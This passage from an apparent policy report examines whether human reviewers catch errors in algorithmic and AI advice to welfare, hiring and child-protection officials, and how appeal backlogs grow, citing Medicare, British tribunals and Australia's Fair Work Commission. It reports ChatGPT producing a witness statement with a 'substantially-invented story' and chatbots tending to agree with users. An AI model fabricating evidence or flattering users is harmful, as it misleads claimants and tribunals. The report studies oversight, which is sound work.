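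Legislation can also make a person's position worse. Robodebt's victims got their money back because the scheme had no lawful basis. If parliament had passed the amendment that the lawyers recommended in 2014, allowing the agency to presume that income was even across the year, Dan could still have fought his debt with payslips, provided he had kept them, but the other claimants would have had much less to sue over. In aged care, the Act and the rules prescribe the method, so an official who agrees with a family that the algorithm misjudged their mother may still have no power to help.

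## Whether human reviewers catch errors, and how to design review

Restoring assessors' power to override the algorithm helps an older Australian only if the assessor notices that the algorithm is wrong. Governments that promise an official will check a computer's output also assume that the official will notice errors. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving officials and other professionals advice that was partly wrong and recording what they did with it.

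### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits a 45-question test on the rules of SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. These caseworkers help people apply but do not decide claims. The test was hard because the researchers based the questions on errors that auditors find in real SNAP cases. The 31 caseworkers who worked alone got 49% right. The other 94 saw a suggested answer beside each question that appeared to come from a chatbot. The researchers had fixed these suggestions in advance so that they were right 53% of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others.

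Caseworkers did much better with accurate advice, scoring 76% when their chatbot was right at least 96% of the time. But on questions where some people saw a wrong suggestion, seeing it lowered accuracy from 38% to about 20%. The harm was greatest on easy questions, where a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Many people evidently gave up answers they would have got right on their own.

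The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was close to zero (0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and the chatbot's quality made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it. As a result, they got 35% of the hard questions wrong even when the advice was perfect. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so an official with the policy manual open might do better.

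Advice can also be discriminatory and still be fairly accurate on average. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The applicants were volunteers who had earlier done sums against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

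A third of the professionals chose applicants unaided. Another third saw recommendations from a fair model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a discriminatory model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as the others followed the fair model. Professionals who chose unaided favoured women, while those with the discriminatory model favoured men, and its advice also put Italian applicants at a disadvantage. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

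Even when the model's advice clearly pointed to one applicant, these professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. They often departed from the advice to suit their own preferences, so their overrides did not remove the discrimination. The payments also gave them a reason to accept the discrimination, because the discriminatory model predicted performance better than the fair one. A benefits official is not paid this way, although a target for finding fraud could have a similar effect. The AI Act relies on human oversight, but the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

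Officials are better at catching errors that are visible in the text. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department on a language model that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claims, for example when a worker and an employer disagree about why the worker left. Eight adjudicators worked through old claims, using the model in alternate weeks. Six quality reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

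The adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and the reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the model's own. But questionnaires written with the model's help were no better overall than those the adjudicators wrote alone, and took only four seconds less on average. An adjudicator can see that a draft question is vague or irrelevant by reading it, but reading Ruth's £1,340 would not reveal an error, because it looks like any other income figure.

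The most encouraging result comes from child protection, where researchers could measure what happened to the children. In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial there covering 4,681 children. For about half the families, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. A broader index of harm also fell, but the drop was only just statistically significant at the usual threshold.

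The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the model did not use, and they seem to have used the score to make better sense of the family's history. Grimon and Mills could not lawfully let the score decide alone, so they estimated how it would have performed and concluded that the teams probably did better. That conclusion depends on their statistical assumptions, whereas the finding that injuries fell rests directly on the random assignment.

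### Earlier studies

Research on reviewers began well before chatbots. It has focused on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's good advice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, looked for a third pattern, in which people selectively follow advice that matches a stereotype.

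Dutch participants in one study saw a prediction that a teacher would perform well or badly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They gave no more weight to predictions from an algorithm than to those from a human expert. But whatever the source, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did not find this difference when they repeated the experiment with civil servants, soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

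A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test whether staff catch a tool's errors. From August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline saw a risk score of 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores shown were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong ones. This held even for the highest-risk calls, where closing a case against the tool's recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

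Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and they were not assigned at random, so the study does not show how often people catch errors in general. But the staff had enough information to doubt a score, because they had spoken to the caller and could open the same records that the model used.

### Job centres in Poland and childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on their personal details and interview answers. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third had very few options. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Clerks had little time to think about each profile, some feared trouble with their supervisors, and some believed the computer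 was objective. The government dropped the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

The low override rate may mean that clerks were careless, but it would also be about right if the software was correct 99.5% of the time. Without an independent check on a sample of profiles, nobody can tell which explanation is correct. It seems unlikely, though, that a short questionnaire would sort people into three groups by job prospects with so few mistakes.

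The Dutch tax authority, which paid childcare benefit, used a self-learning model to score applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the official received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. An official who knows only that something is supposed to be wrong can mistake a missing signature for confirmation.

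The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and reclaimed large sums, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause. The authority also read the law as requiring it to reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, and a better-informed reviewer alone could not have changed that reading.

### Why experiments and offices give different results

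Experiments often put staff in better conditions than they have at work. In the Colorado unemployment trial, Magesh and colleagues also compared the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI with those the department had sent for the same claims. The quality reviewers preferred the trial versions 56% of the time and the historical ones 26% of the time, an improvement that had nothing to do with AI. Managers had helped choose the participants, who may have been unusually good. The participants also had no backlog, saw the relevant data on one screen and knew that researchers would read their work. A department should therefore expect less vigilance in daily use than it measures in a trial.

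The comparison also shows that a department could overrate the tool by judging it only against historical questionnaires. The model's own drafts beat those questionnaires by 54% to 31% in a small set of 90 comparisons, but attentive adjudicators wrote equally good questionnaires without the tool.

Errors are also much rarer in a working system than in an experiment. The worst chatbot in the SNAP test was wrong on 21 of 45 questions. If a benefits system is wrong once in 50 cases, an official will be right to agree with it 49 times for every mistake, and checking will come to feel pointless. Participants in an experiment also face no consequences for disagreeing, whereas a Polish clerk might have had to explain the disagreement to a supervisor.

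Experience with a tool can change behaviour in either direction. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) examines the effect of repeated use, which remains unresolved, and separates trials in real workplaces from those in contrived settings. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI assistant, and the researchers planted faults that caused no obvious failure. Participants fixed 10 of 36 faults in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. But Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of a chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers, found that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot, so the chatbot's accuracy in a test is weak evidence of its effect on most clients.

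An experiment can also make reviewers look worse than they are. The hiring professionals saw only the facts the model had, so they had little to add except their preferences. Allegheny's hotline staff also had the caller's account. Access to information the model lacked probably explains more of the difference between good and bad reviewing than whether a study took place in a laboratory, because reviewers also did badly with the Polish and Dutch systems, which were in daily use.

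### Ten minutes or one

If the housing office wants an official to spend ten minutes checking each of 10,000 outputs, the work takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. At one minute each, it takes about 167 hours. The ten minutes might consist of one to open the file and read the output, four to read what the claimant sent, three to compare the main facts with their source, and two to write down the reasons. One minute leaves time only for the first step, so the official could notice a refusal addressed to the wrong person but could not compare the income figure with a payslip.

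Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, and that a ten-minute check corrects 70% of them and a one-minute check 20%. These rates are invented, but the lower one is about the share of questions that the SNAP caseworkers answered correctly after a wrong suggestion. The caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds per question. The longer check corrects 350 errors and leaves 150, while the shorter one corrects 100 and leaves 400. If the shorter check also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,500 correct outputs, it adds 95 errors, for a net reduction of five.

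The short check takes 1.7 hours of staff time per correction and the long one takes 4.8, so a manager who counts corrections per hour would still prefer the short check. That measure leaves out the 95 new errors and the 400 people who are still wrongly treated. Every file now also records that a person reviewed it.

The office could instead spend the same 167 hours on ten-minute checks of 1,000 outputs chosen at random. On the same assumptions, officials would find 35 of about 50 errors in the sample. That is fewer than the short check finds, but they would have time to trace each one to its cause. Sample checks cannot replace individual review where the law requires a person to consider each decision, since spot checks do not count as meaningful involvement under the British regulator's draft test.

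Some offices would rather send officials only the outputs the model seems least certain about. The workload then depends heavily on technical choices. Yorke applied one rule to eight versions of the same classifier, flagging every output that scored below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. For 10,000 outputs, at ten minutes per flagged output, review would take between 15 and 683 hours. Yorke's scores did not measure the probability that an answer was right, so an office would also have to test whether errors were more common among the flagged outputs.

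### Building a review that can find mistakes

Reviewers need the power to replace the system's output, and should not need permission to correct an ordinary error. Social workers in the Colorado child-protection trial had this freedom and used it well. But Green cites evidence that American judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice in ways that make decisions worse. The hiring professionals used their freedom to favour people they preferred, and also asked for guidance on when to override. A sensible rule would allow officials to override the system only if it lacked a fact, got one wrong or misapplied a legal condition. They would have to name that fact or condition, and a general impression of the claimant would not be enough.

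Reviewers also need the original file, because a summary can leave out the information that would reveal its mistake. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, a participant described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary described something completely different, and she found out only because she read it. A colleague who received only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

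An assistant can still help people find the relevant part of a file. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who rated whether statements were factually correct did significantly better when they saw search results and selected evidence. Seeing the AI's verdict or its confidence did not help significantly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar benefit for court files in which a creditor seeks an order against someone who never responded to the lawsuit. Reviewers with an assistant that cited passages were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, and usually finished each check in about a quarter to a third less time. These files resemble uncontested benefit refusals, because no opponent points out mistakes in either.

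A more informative display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Staff satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well a review system works. All eight Colorado adjudicators called their drafting tool useful, although it did not improve the average questionnaire.

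The order in which reviewers see information probably matters. The Colorado child-protection teams heard the whole allegation read out before anyone looked at the score, although the trial did not compare this with other orders. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that online volunteers copied fewer wrong recommendations when they had to think first, for example by giving an answer before seeing the advice. An office could hide the system's figure until the official has entered the claimant's earnings from a payslip. This would lose much of the time that automation saves, so an office might do it only for a random share of cases and for every discretionary decision.

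To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, the office can put cases with known errors into the queue and count how many they catch. It must remove these cases before any letter goes out, and it should tell staff about the practice. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. For one official who catches five of ten, the range is about 19% to 81%. The office can therefore use the results to detect a failing review process, but they are too uncertain to rank individuals. The planted errors should also resemble real ones. For example, if the most common mistakes involve holiday pay, the office should plant those rather than missing surnames.

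Planted errors also make override rates easier to interpret. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and officials change 0.5%, they are catching at most one error in ten. The office should break the rate down by decision type and claimant group, because the hiring experiment suggests that officials may override more readily for people like themselves. Someone also has to act on the figures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes layered oversight, in which the person handling a case can ignore the AI's assessment and a separate overseer who monitors the whole system can stop it.

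Speed targets can undermine human review by discouraging overrides. An official expected to clear 60 cases an hour can agree with the system in a minute, but an override with written reasons might take 15 minutes and put the official 14 cases behind. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure increases overreliance on automated advice, and that having to answer to other people reduces it. A public body could leave overrides out of the target, or set no target for cases under review.

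A claimant's request for review should go to someone outside the team that made the decision or runs the system, because that person has no earlier choice to defend. Independence does not guarantee effective review, however. The American veterans' board used a separate team of lawyers, and their reviews made no measurable difference. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who rated themselves proficient in the programming language were better at overseeing the assistant, while experience with AI tools made no difference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less automation bias in a sample from the US Military Academy than in the general public, and identifies training as one way to reduce it. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

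| Feature | Evidence so far | What a test on officials could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Power to override | Partly tested: used well in child protection, poorly in the hiring experiment | Overrides with and without a supervisor's approval |
| Original file and cited passages | Tested on fact-checking and court files | Officials with the file and officials with only a summary |
| First judgement before the output | Tested on online volunteers | Cases that hide the system's figure at first and cases that show it |
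| Planted errors | Tested as a way to measure attention, not to improve it | Catch rates in teams that expect planted errors and teams that do not |
| No speed targets that punish disagreement | Plausible; research on time pressure supports it indirectly | Offices that exempt overrides from targets and offices that count them |
| Recorded override rates | Plausible | Error rates before and after managers start to act on the figures |
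| Reviewer outside the original team | Plausible; the veterans' board is a warning | The same cases sent to inside and outside reviewers |

Even a reviewer with all these advantages would have to ask Ruth for her payslip, because it is not in her file. Calling all 10,000 refused claimants for five minutes each would take 833 hours, but the office could choose to call only those whose income is up to 15% over the limit, which includes Ruth at £1,340. If a fifth of the refusals fell in that range, the calls would take about 167 hours, the same as spending one minute on every file.

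## Why appeals outgrow capacity

Claimants whom the office does not call have to challenge a refusal themselves, and a tribunal has to hear their appeals. Whether the tribunal keeps up depends on how many adverse decisions the public body makes, what share of them people challenge, and how many cases the tribunal can finish in a year.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

The calculation has three steps:

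- appeals per year = adverse decisions × appeal rate
- yearly growth in the backlog = appeals − capacity
- wait for someone appealing now = backlog ÷ capacity

The backlog is the number of challenges the tribunal has received but not yet decided. Dividing it by yearly capacity gives the number of years the tribunal needs to decide those challenges.

A hypothetical benefits office makes 50,000 adverse decisions a year, and 4% are appealed. The tribunal receives 2,000 appeals and can decide 2,100, so it keeps up. The office then automates and makes 500,000 adverse decisions a year. If the appeal rate stays at 4%, the tribunal receives 20,000 appeals, decides 2,100 and ends the year with a backlog of 17,900. Anyone who appeals then will wait about 8.5 years. After a second such year, the wait will be about 17 years.

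The tribunal had little spare capacity to begin with. It would have fallen behind at 52,500 decisions a year, only 5% more than the office was taking. Even if the office went back to 50,000, the tribunal could decide only 100 old cases a year and would need 179 years to clear the backlog. To clear it in three years, the tribunal would have to decide nearly 8,000 cases a year, almost four times its capacity.

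Published waiting times are slow to show the problem because tribunals usually report the average age of the cases they have finished. A tribunal that takes the oldest cases first would spend all of that first year on appeals from the first five or six weeks. Its finished cases would have waited about 23 weeks on average, but a person appealing in December would face a wait of 8.5 years.

### What happens if the appeal rate changes

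The example assumes that people still appeal at the same rate when refusals become ten times as common. The table keeps the tribunal's capacity at 2,100 and varies the appeal rate.

| Adverse decisions a year | Appeal rate | Appeals | Backlog after one year | Wait for a new appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4% | 2,000 | None | No queue |
| 500,000 | 0.42% | 2,100 | None | No queue |
| 500,000 | 2% | 10,000 | 7,900 | 3.8 years |
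| 500,000 | 4% | 20,000 | 17,900 | 8.5 years |
| 500,000 | 6% | 30,000 | 27,900 | 13.3 years |

Even if the rate halves, the tribunal falls far behind. It keeps up only if the rate drops to about a tenth of its original level.

The appeal rate could fall because the new decisions concern small sums, or because the letters explain them well enough that people see they are right. But long waits also discourage people from appealing, so a backlog can slow its own growth by driving away some of the people the tribunal exists to help. The rate could also rise, perhaps because a faulty program refuses many people who can easily prove the refusal wrong, or because appealing becomes easier.

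Rizzotti and Tomlinson express the number of asylum appeals as the product of four factors: applications, decisions per application received, the share of decisions that are refusals, and appeals per refusal. Automation could change any of these. An easier online form could bring in more applications, faster processing could increase decisions per application received, a stricter data check could increase the share of refusals, and a chatbot that drafts appeals could increase appeals per refusal.

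The method uses logarithms to work out how much each factor contributed to a rise, because the logarithms of multiplied factors add up. In the example, if decisions rise tenfold while the appeal rate halves, appeals rise fivefold. The decisions then account for ln 10 ÷ ln 5, or 143% of the rise, and the lower appeal rate for −43%, which together make 100%. The method doesn't explain why any factor changed, so even a large share for "more decisions" would not prove that a computer was responsible.

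### Medicare's hearing backlog

Something similar to the invented example happened in Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Medicare processes more than a billion bills from hospitals, doctors and suppliers each year, and it rejected 128 million in the 2014 fiscal year. Anyone who loses out can appeal through four levels inside the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and then go to court. At the third level an administrative law judge holds a hearing, and the law generally allows 90 days for a decision.

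Appeals to these judges rose from 41,733 in 2010 to 432,534 in 2014, according to GAO's *Medicare Fee-for-Service* (2016). In 2015 HHS reported that the judges were receiving more than a year's work every eight weeks, over six times what they could decide in that time. In 2014 they missed the general 90-day limit in 96% of decisions. CBS News reported that the average wait grew from 94 days in the 2009 fiscal year to 819 days in the first half of 2016.

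HHS said appeals rose mainly because it was checking bills more aggressively and because hospitals and other providers had become more willing to appeal. Private companies called recovery auditors did some of the checking, looking for bills that Medicare should not have paid. *Senate Report 114-177* notes that they received 9% to 12.5% of the amounts they corrected, which gave them a financial incentive to find mistakes. Appeals over hospital and other inpatient stays made up two-thirds of the increase at the hearing level.

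The overall appeal rate gave little warning of the growth in hearings. HHS counted 123 million rejected bills in the 2015 fiscal year, and providers and patients appealed 3.7 million of them, or 3%. The rate was 2.9% the next year. Between 2010 and 2014, first-level appeals grew by only 62%, while hearings grew tenfold. An increase in rejected bills cannot explain that difference by itself. Either hospitals pursued the same kinds of dispute further, or the auditors were rejecting bills that hospitals would not give up. A benefits tribunal shouldn't expect the same pattern, because a hospital with a legal department and thousands of dollars at stake behaves differently from a cleaner who has lost a housing supplement.

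The rules also created unnecessary appeals. Medicare pays for home oxygen equipment month by month, and a supplier who won an appeal over one month's rental generally could not apply the result to other months, so each month needed its own appeal even though the dispute was the same. An automated system that repeats a mistake every month would cause the same problem for benefit claimants unless the first successful appeal also corrected later payments.

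Medicare is strong evidence that appeals can outgrow capacity, but weak evidence about the role of automation. Software helps to find suspicious bills and can reject some outright, but a dispute over a hospital stay often depends on whether the patient needed to be admitted, which a reviewer has to judge from the medical record. Neither of HHS's explanations depends on a computer having made the decision. An agency can create more appeals than its judges can handle just by paying contractors to look for more mistakes.

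### How the Medicare backlog came down

In 2014 the American Hospital Association and several hospitals sued HHS for missing the legal time limits. The district court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. After the case resumed, Judge James Boasberg ordered HHS to clear the backlog by the end of 2020. HealthLeaders reported in 2018 that the department did not expect to meet that deadline. In November 2018 Boasberg extended it to the end of the 2022 fiscal year, with yearly targets. By then the average wait was more than three years, according to RACmonitor's *Court Orders HHS to Clear Medicare Appeals Backlog By 2022*.

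The number of pending appeals had already fallen from more than 886,000 in 2015 to 417,198 at the end of 2018 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Medicare appeals backlog down more than 52% since 2015, HHS reports*, 2019). The new timetable can have contributed little to this fall, and in 2018 HHS was still planning to hire about 80 more judges. Two other changes probably did more. From 2014 Medicare offered hospitals part of the disputed money if they withdrew their appeals and gave up the right to bring new ones over the same claims. Appeals from recovery audits also almost disappeared, falling from nearly 50,000 at the end of 2015 to 774 in 2018. JD Supra lists smaller measures, including settlement conferences, telephone discussions and deciding a group of claims from a statistical sample.

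The extra judges mattered more in the second half. Congress paid for 170 judge-led teams, and the backlog had fallen to 52,641 by the end of 2021, according to the American Hospital Association's *As a result of AHA lawsuit, HHS continues to reduce appeals backlog* (2022). In September 2022 the department told the court that it was unlikely to clear the backlog on time. Eight years after the lawsuit began, 19,802 appeals remained, according to the American Hospital Association (2022).

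HHS had options that a benefits tribunal usually lacks. It could offer to settle a hospital's appeal for part of its value, and the hospital could weigh the offer against years of delay. A benefits claimant who needs the money for rent would be under much more pressure to accept a poor offer, even with a strong case.

### British tribunals

Britain's tribunals had nearly 330,000 open cases between people and public bodies in early 2026, more than the previous peak of 313,000 in 2013. The 2013 backlog fell to 140,000 within about a year, after reforms that removed some appeal rights and sent other disputes elsewhere. The government, like Medicare, reduced the number of appeals instead of paying for enough hearings.

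In a study for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research organisation, Rizzotti and Tomlinson find that appeals have risen for different reasons in different tribunals. In asylum cases, growth in claims accounts for about 69% of the rise since the mid-2010s and faster decision-making by the Home Office for about 35%. A slightly higher appeal rate adds 6%, and a lower refusal rate subtracts 11%.

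The Home Office sped up its asylum decisions in 2023, well before it gave its AI summary tool to every asylum caseworker, so the tool cannot explain the original acceleration. People waiting for the Home Office received their decisions sooner, and those it refused joined a queue at the tribunal. Successful automation would have the same effect. A department that measures only its own waiting times would count this as a success.

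Appeals about support for children with special educational needs show why it is risky to assume a fixed appeal rate. Families brought 7.7 appeals for every 100 requests for support in 2016–17 and 18.1 in 2025–26. This increase accounts for 44% of the growth in appeals, and growth in requests accounts for the rest. Councils' refusal rate hardly changed. Families who go through with an appeal almost always win at least part of what they want, and Rizzotti and Tomlinson suggest that this may encourage others to appeal.

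By contrast, claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, rose by 9% between 2019–20 and 2025–26, while appeals fell by 8% because fewer people went through mandatory reconsideration and on to the tribunal.

Benefit and immigration tribunals now finish about half as many cases per sitting day as in the early 2010s, perhaps because the simpler cases no longer reach them. Most of that decline was over by 2018–19, so it does not explain the recent rise. Judges also have to adjourn a larger share of hearings, now around one in five in benefit cases and one in four in immigration cases.

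Rizzotti and Tomlinson then calculate how much more capacity would have kept the backlog level over the four years to 2024–25. This depends only on the ratio of appeals received to appeals finished, so a tribunal that receives 135 cases for every 100 it finishes needs 35% more capacity, either through extra sitting days or by finishing more cases each day. They put the shortfall at 13% for benefits, 21% for special educational needs and 35% for immigration and asylum. For benefits, that meant about 2,500 more sitting days a year, or 0.6 more cases per sitting day. They caution that the tribunals might not have been able to find the judges, staff and rooms. These gaps are still much smaller than Medicare's, and a government that had acted early could have closed at least the smallest at modest cost.

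The gap for benefits has since widened. Between April and June 2026 the tribunal received 46,000 benefit and child support appeals, 55% more than a year earlier, and finished 31,000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). By the same method, it would have needed almost 50% more capacity to keep up that quarter. Immigration appeals fell by 21% to 22,000 and the tribunal finished 30% more of them, but it still received more than it finished.

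These figures also confirm that published waits, which cover only finished cases, lag behind the backlog. Benefit cases that ended that quarter had taken 37 weeks on average. At the end of June the tribunal had 129,000 open cases, more than a year's work at its current pace, though the ministry thinks that count may be about 5,000 too high. Immigration cases had taken 65 weeks on average, and the 156,000 still open amounted to about 2.3 years' work. People who appealed in the summer of 2026 can therefore expect to wait much longer than the official averages, unless the tribunals speed up or many of the people ahead of them withdraw.

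### Canadian visas and German property tax

Canada's Federal Court reviews decisions on visas, permits and asylum, and now receives several times as many immigration cases a year as it did before the pandemic. Some immigration lawyers blame automation, particularly Chinook, a tool that displays many applications together in a spreadsheet-like format and helps officers insert standard wording into their reasons. They argue that officers refuse people too quickly and explain too little, so applicants go to court to find out what went wrong. The immigration department says that Chinook makes no decisions and that an officer considers every application.

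The lawyers' account is plausible, because a person who receives a stock paragraph can't tell whether anyone read the file. But a rise in court cases does not prove it. The department also received many more applications over the same period, and if the same share of refusals went to court, more refusals would lead to more cases even if the quality of decisions had not changed. The government's limits on international students also make the cause of the rise harder to identify. To isolate the tool's effect, the department would have to compare similar applications that officers handled with and without it, and publish how many in each group were refused and how many of those refusals went to court.

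Canadian applicants also need the court's permission for a full hearing. Judges can dismiss weak cases on paper, so some filings take less court time than others. The simple formula counts every appeal equally, so it would overstate the delay if most of the new cases failed at the permission stage and understate it if more of them deserved a hearing.

When Germany revalued about 36 million properties for a reformed property tax, owners filed millions of objections. An objection is a request for the tax office to review its decision before any court case. The offices could hardly have issued so many valuation notices so quickly without computers, and many notices got little individual attention from an official. But many owners objected because they doubted that the valuation rules were constitutional, not because they thought a computer had made a mistake. They had only a month to object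 before the notice became final, so associations of taxpayers and homeowners encouraged them to object as a precaution.

When millions of taxpayers object on the same legal question, tax offices can leave the objections pending while a few test cases go through the courts. If the highest courts rule against the taxpayers, Germany's Tax Code allows the authorities to reject all the remaining objections on that point by a single general order. A large backlog of this kind is much less alarming than its size suggests, because the main limit is the time the courts need for the test cases. An objection to a mistake in an individual notice, such as the wrong floor area, still needs an official to look at it, and it can get lost among the objections to the law.

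Automated systems tend to produce both kinds of dispute. Everyone who is refused because a program treats "earned" as "received" raises the same question as Ruth, and one ruling could answer it. But someone would still have to establish how much each person earned.

### Appeals drafted with AI

All these examples concern public bodies making decisions faster or in greater numbers. Language models also make those decisions easier to challenge. The best evidence so far comes from Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal that hears disputes between workers and employers rather than appeals against public bodies' decisions. Most of its cases are about dismissal, pay, discrimination and bullying.

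The Fair Work Commission received 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, nearly as many as in the whole of the previous year, which was a record, according to its *General Manager statement* (2026). At that pace, it would receive about 53,000 in the full year, a rise of a fifth. The Commission expected its total workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years. It also had to cut its budget by about 11%, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026), so each dollar has to cover nearly twice as much work.

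The Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, tested how easy it had become to make a claim. Dynamic Business reports that he told ChatGPT he had lost his job and gave it a few basic facts. In under ten minutes he had an application ready to file and a witness statement containing "a substantially-invented story". The chatbot also suggested he could expect between A$15,000 and A$40,000.

Hatcher concluded that AI was the principal cause of the growth, calling this "the only reasonable inference", according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. He had noticed AI-generated language throughout the applications, and the labour market had not changed enough to explain the increase.

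The Commission then paid a consultancy to investigate. About 40% of the 408 applicants surveyed had used generative AI to prepare or manage their case, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* (2026). Commission members thought they saw signs of its use by one or both sides in 50% to 75% of the cases they handled in the six months to March 2026.

These numbers allow a rough check on Hatcher's conclusion. If there are now 170 cases for every 100 three years ago, the extra 70 are 41% of today's total. AI could therefore explain the whole increase only if nearly all of the 40% of applicants who used it would not have applied without it. It could explain more than half of the increase if six in ten of them would not have applied. That is believable, particularly if some applicants did not admit to using AI, but the survey figures alone do not establish it.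 The Commission's general manager lists other pressures on its workload, including several major cases on pay and conditions and about 1,400 rulings on jurisdiction required by a court decision.

Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) summarises research on three ways AI could increase the number of claims. Chatbots direct people who cannot claim unfair dismissal to another kind of claim they can make. They reduce the paperwork, thinking and stress that used to make some people give up before applying. They also set out the steps and assess the chances of winning, which gives people more confidence to go ahead. That confidence can be misplaced, because chatbots tend to agree with the user.

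A weak claim at the Commission also carries little financial risk because each side normally pays its own costs, as the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth points out in *AI-assisted Fair Work Commission Claims* (2026). Benefit appeals in Britain are free and also carry little risk of paying the other side's costs, so they would be open to similar growth.

AI-drafted cases can also take longer to decide. Mondaq's *AI Slop v Fair Work Commission* describes a man who lost an unfair dismissal case and filed an appeal of a few short paragraphs. He then pasted the ruling into Google's AI and submitted a new version with nine grounds. The appeal panel considered all nine and found none arguable. In New Zealand, a tenant used AI to claim $40,000 from a landlord over problems including unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer, and won $80, according to The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal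 says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026).

In the formula, this both raises the appeal rate and lowers capacity. The benefits office that makes 50,000 adverse decisions a year could cause a backlog without automating anything. If the appeal rate rose from 4% to 5%, the tribunal would receive 2,500 appeals a year. If each appeal also took 10% longer, the tribunal could decide only about 1,900. The backlog would grow by about 590 a year, and after one year a new appellant would wait around 16 weeks, where previously there was no queue. With 500,000 decisions a year, the same changes would make that wait about 12 years.

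Tribunals can use AI too. The Fair Work Commission is developing a tool to help staff check workplace agreements and is considering an AI voice agent for its helpline. In a separate pilot, staff contact both sides within about 14 days to try to settle the dispute informally, and early results suggest that many cases can end quickly this way. These measures do not give judges more hours for the cases that need a hearing.

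Some of the extra claims deserve to succeed. The Commission's research found that AI can improve access to justice, and the more careful users checked the chatbot's answers and asked it to argue against their case. A benefits appeal often depends on a simple fact that the claimant does not know is relevant. If a chatbot had asked Ruth whether her pay included holiday money, it would have given her a good reason to appeal, and the tribunal would have been wrong to regard her case as an unnecessary burden.

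Evidence from benefit and immigration tribunals is much thinner. The 55% rise in British benefit appeals came while chatbots were in wide use, but the official statistics do not record who used one, and the ministry says it is too early to tell whether the rise will last. Appellants won 60% of the hearings that ended between April and June 2026, the same share as a year before. This is only weak evidence that the new cases are as strong as earlier ones, because most of the cases decided that spring dated from 2025, before the sharpest part of the rise. In the immigration tribunal, 17% of the cases that closed in the same quarter ended because nobody had paid the appeal fee, up from 9%. People may be starting appeals in minutes and then deciding not to continue, or more of them may be unable to afford the fee.

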